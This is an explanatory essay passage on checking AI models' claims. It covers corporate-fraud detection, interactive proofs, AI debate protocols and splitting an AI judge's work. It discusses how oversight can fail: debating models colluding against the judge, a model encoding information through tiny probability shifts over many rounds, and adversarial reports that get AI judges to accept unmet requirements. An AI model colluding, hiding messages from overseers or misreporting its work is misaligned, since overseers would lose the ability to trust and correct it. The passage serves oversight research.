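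*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection relied less on auditors, investors and the financial regulator than on employees, the media and industry regulators. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to inside information or stood to earn a reward.

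These are shares of the frauds that somebody detected, so they don't give a catch rate. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate is based on former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which came under much closer scrutiny after the firm collapsed, making existing frauds more likely to surface. That third includes the frauds auditors catch, so the auditors' own catch rate can't be higher, and it is probably much lower given how many frauds other people expose. There is no matching estimate for honest misstatements, so the figures don't show how much of the difficulty comes from concealment.

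For the manager, the large share of tips is a reason to look for evidence the assistant doesn't control. An auditor mostly sees records the company has prepared, while an employee may have seen what happened. A server's own log of which files the assistant opened is more like the employee's evidence than the assistant's summary of its work is.

### Questions with a known chance of exposing a false claim

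A random audit is likely to miss a single error because most of the changes it could pick are fine. Interactive proofs, which inspired prover-verifier games, can avoid this problem. The verifier asks the prover questions, and its random choices limit the chance that it accepts a false claim, whatever the prover answers. This is a form of soundness that allows a small, known probability of error.

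Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the idea to a person who has to decide whether to believe a language model. One of their examples is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/J, however the model made it. That bound can be very weak. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, the organiser would have to check 190 to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict.

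A better question makes a single error show up much more often. The standard example, which Zhang and colleagues also use, is a test devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. A verifier who checked one random entry of C would find a single wrong number one time in a million. Freivalds's verifier instead picks a random column r of 1,000 zeros and ones and tests whether

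```
A(Br) = Cr
```

This takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing AB by the schoolbook method. If C is wrong anywhere, the test detects the error at least half the time. To see why, let D be AB − C, and suppose the entry of D in row i and column j isn't zero. Switching the jth digit of r between zero and one changes the ith number in Dr by that entry, so Dr can't be zero both before and after the switch. The possible choices of r therefore form pairs that differ only in the jth digit, and at least one choice in each pair exposes the error. After 20 independent tests, the chance of missing the error is below one in a million, wherever the prover put it.

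Zhang and colleagues allow for people making mistakes even in simple checks. They assume one limit on how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim and another on how often the person performs the check wrongly. If these limits are 50% and 5%, a false claim passes each check at most 55% of the time and passes eight in a row at most about 0.8% of the time. The checks don't have to be independent, and the person can choose questions based on earlier answers, as long as the limits hold after every possible conversation.

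The checks also reject some true claims. Suppose an honest model answers a question adequately 99% of the time and the person then checks the answer correctly 95% of the time. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all eight checks is (0.99 × 0.95)⁸, or about 61%. More checks would catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. They would also tire the person or leave less time for each check, which would raise the person's error rate, which the calculation treats as fixed.

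The theorem assumes these limits, so someone has to justify them for each task. For the schedule and the multiplication, they follow from the random choice. The manager can't use the reviewer's 82.5% catch rate instead, because it is an average over honest mistakes and the theorem requires a figure that holds against any strategy. Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure with a second language model as the verifier. The verifier rejected most of the deliberately wrong arguments in two tests, but the answers it accepted were more accurate than the rest only for some combinations of task and models. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often a person would get the checks wrong.

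The theorem also covers only claims that are definitely true or false, such as "this function never refunds more than the customer paid". It doesn't cover claims like "this design is sensible".

### Debate and flaws that nobody can locate

In debate, a second model looks for the flaw, so the judge doesn't have to know where to look. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a protocol that other researchers published in 2024. One model claims that a long process, some of whose steps may depend on human judgement, would end in "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and the other disputes this.

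The first model goes through the process and states, for each step, the probability that the result is 1 rather than 0. A random number then determines the result. To produce it, each model contributes a random number, and the protocol adds the two and keeps only the fractional part, so neither model can steer the total as long as the other's number is random. The second model can stop at any step and challenge the stated probability. The judge then samples that step repeatedly and decides which model was right.

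If the claim is true, the first model has a strategy that wins at least 2/3 of the time against any opponent. The original proof gives the second model a matching guarantee when the claim is false. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes both guarantees more reliable. The judge examines only one step, however long the process is.

This requires that small errors in the stated probabilities change the final answer by at most K times their size. The judge's work grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the formula gives a minimum of 19 million samples to settle one dispute, so nobody would run this version with human judges. It is useful because it shows that the judge's work need not grow with the length of the process.

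The protocol also needs an opponent that tries to win and can find the faulty step. The opponent won't try to win if the two models cooperate against the judge, and it won't find the faulty step if they share a blind spot. Even an opponent that can tell the conclusion is wrong may be unable to find the faulty step, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020.

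Suppose a model argues that a very large number is prime because it has no divisor in the first range, none in the second, and so on through a million ranges. Standard tests can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so the opponent knows at least one step is false. Finding out which one means finding a divisor, which is far harder. In this case the judge could run the same test, but often the judge can assess a claim only through the argument's steps. A judge who accepts every argument in which the opponent can't point to a flaw will let false claims win, but one who rejects such arguments whenever the opponent objects in general terms will also reject long, correct ones.

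In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a way around this. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. An estimator that doesn't know which smaller claim is false can give them all a slightly lower probability, and a prover that can't find the false one either won't know which estimate to attack. The estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

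For a true claim to win, the prover has to find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its steps. A chain of 1,000 independent, necessary steps isn't stable. If the probability of each step falls from 100% to 99.9%, the conclusion's probability falls from 100% to about 37%. An argument with several separate lines of support is more stable. It's an open question how many of the claims people will want to check have stable arguments. The answer matters because a debate that can't establish true claims isn't much use, even if it never accepts false ones.

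Holland and colleagues describe another limit, which applies even when the verdict is correct. Several strategies may win the same debate, and a model can choose among them for reasons other than winning. In their analysis of the 2024 protocol, a model shifts its stated probabilities by amounts too small to change the outcome. Over many rounds, these shifts can reveal a lot about something the debate was not supposed to address. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for persistent small deviations, which limits how much a model can reveal this way but doesn't prevent it entirely.

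A guarantee about verdicts therefore covers only errors that make the debated claim false. If the two models debate whether the refund function accepts requests on day thirty, the judge may reach the right answer without learning anything about the missing discount. The manager has to choose claims that together rule out the harms the company cares about.

### Splitting the judge's work

Interactive proofs and debates both replace one large judgement with smaller ones. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) tested whether this helps an ordinary AI judge decide which of a long list of requirements a piece of work meets. They divided the list among separate runs of the judge, each of which saw all the evidence but ruled on only some of the requirements.

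In the main test, an adversary wrote eight reports defending the same work and submitted the one that won the most approval. The work consisted of attempts to replicate published research, and experts had already decided which requirements each attempt met. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, dividing the list of requirements lowered the share of unmet requirements that the judge accepted. This share fell on all four attempts, by an average of 9.0 percentage points, and the largest drop was from 30.3% to 4.2%.

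More computing power did not substitute for dividing the judge's work. On one list of 116 requirements, without an adversary, a single run scored 0.60 for agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still scored 0.60 when given as much computing power as the divided judge, which scored 0.79. Akinwande and colleagues think that a judge with too many decisions to make leaves some requirements unexamined and settles them on superficial cues, which a favourable report can supply.

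If so, dividing the list helps only where the judge would have noticed the problem if it had looked. This fits the results, which showed a reduction of only 2.5 to 3.8 points when the judge could assess each claim about a program from a small part of the code, and no clear benefit when it reviewed unrelated patches.

Dividing the list also helped less against an adversary that argued persuasively for each requirement. In a test on legal documents, the judge using the divided list still accepted 40% of unmet requirements. Adding a model that argued the opposite case lowered this to 16%. When the adversary could revise its arguments over five rounds, the judge accepted 39% of unmet requirements at least once with the opposing model and 55% without it. The opposing model also led the judge to reject 24–31% of the requirements that the work met.

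These are measurements against particular adversaries, not bounds like those in an interactive proof, so a better adversary might do more damage. Asking the judge for smaller decisions can still make such a bound easier to justify, because a judge is more likely to be reliable at comparing two entries in a schedule than at finding every fault in a long document.
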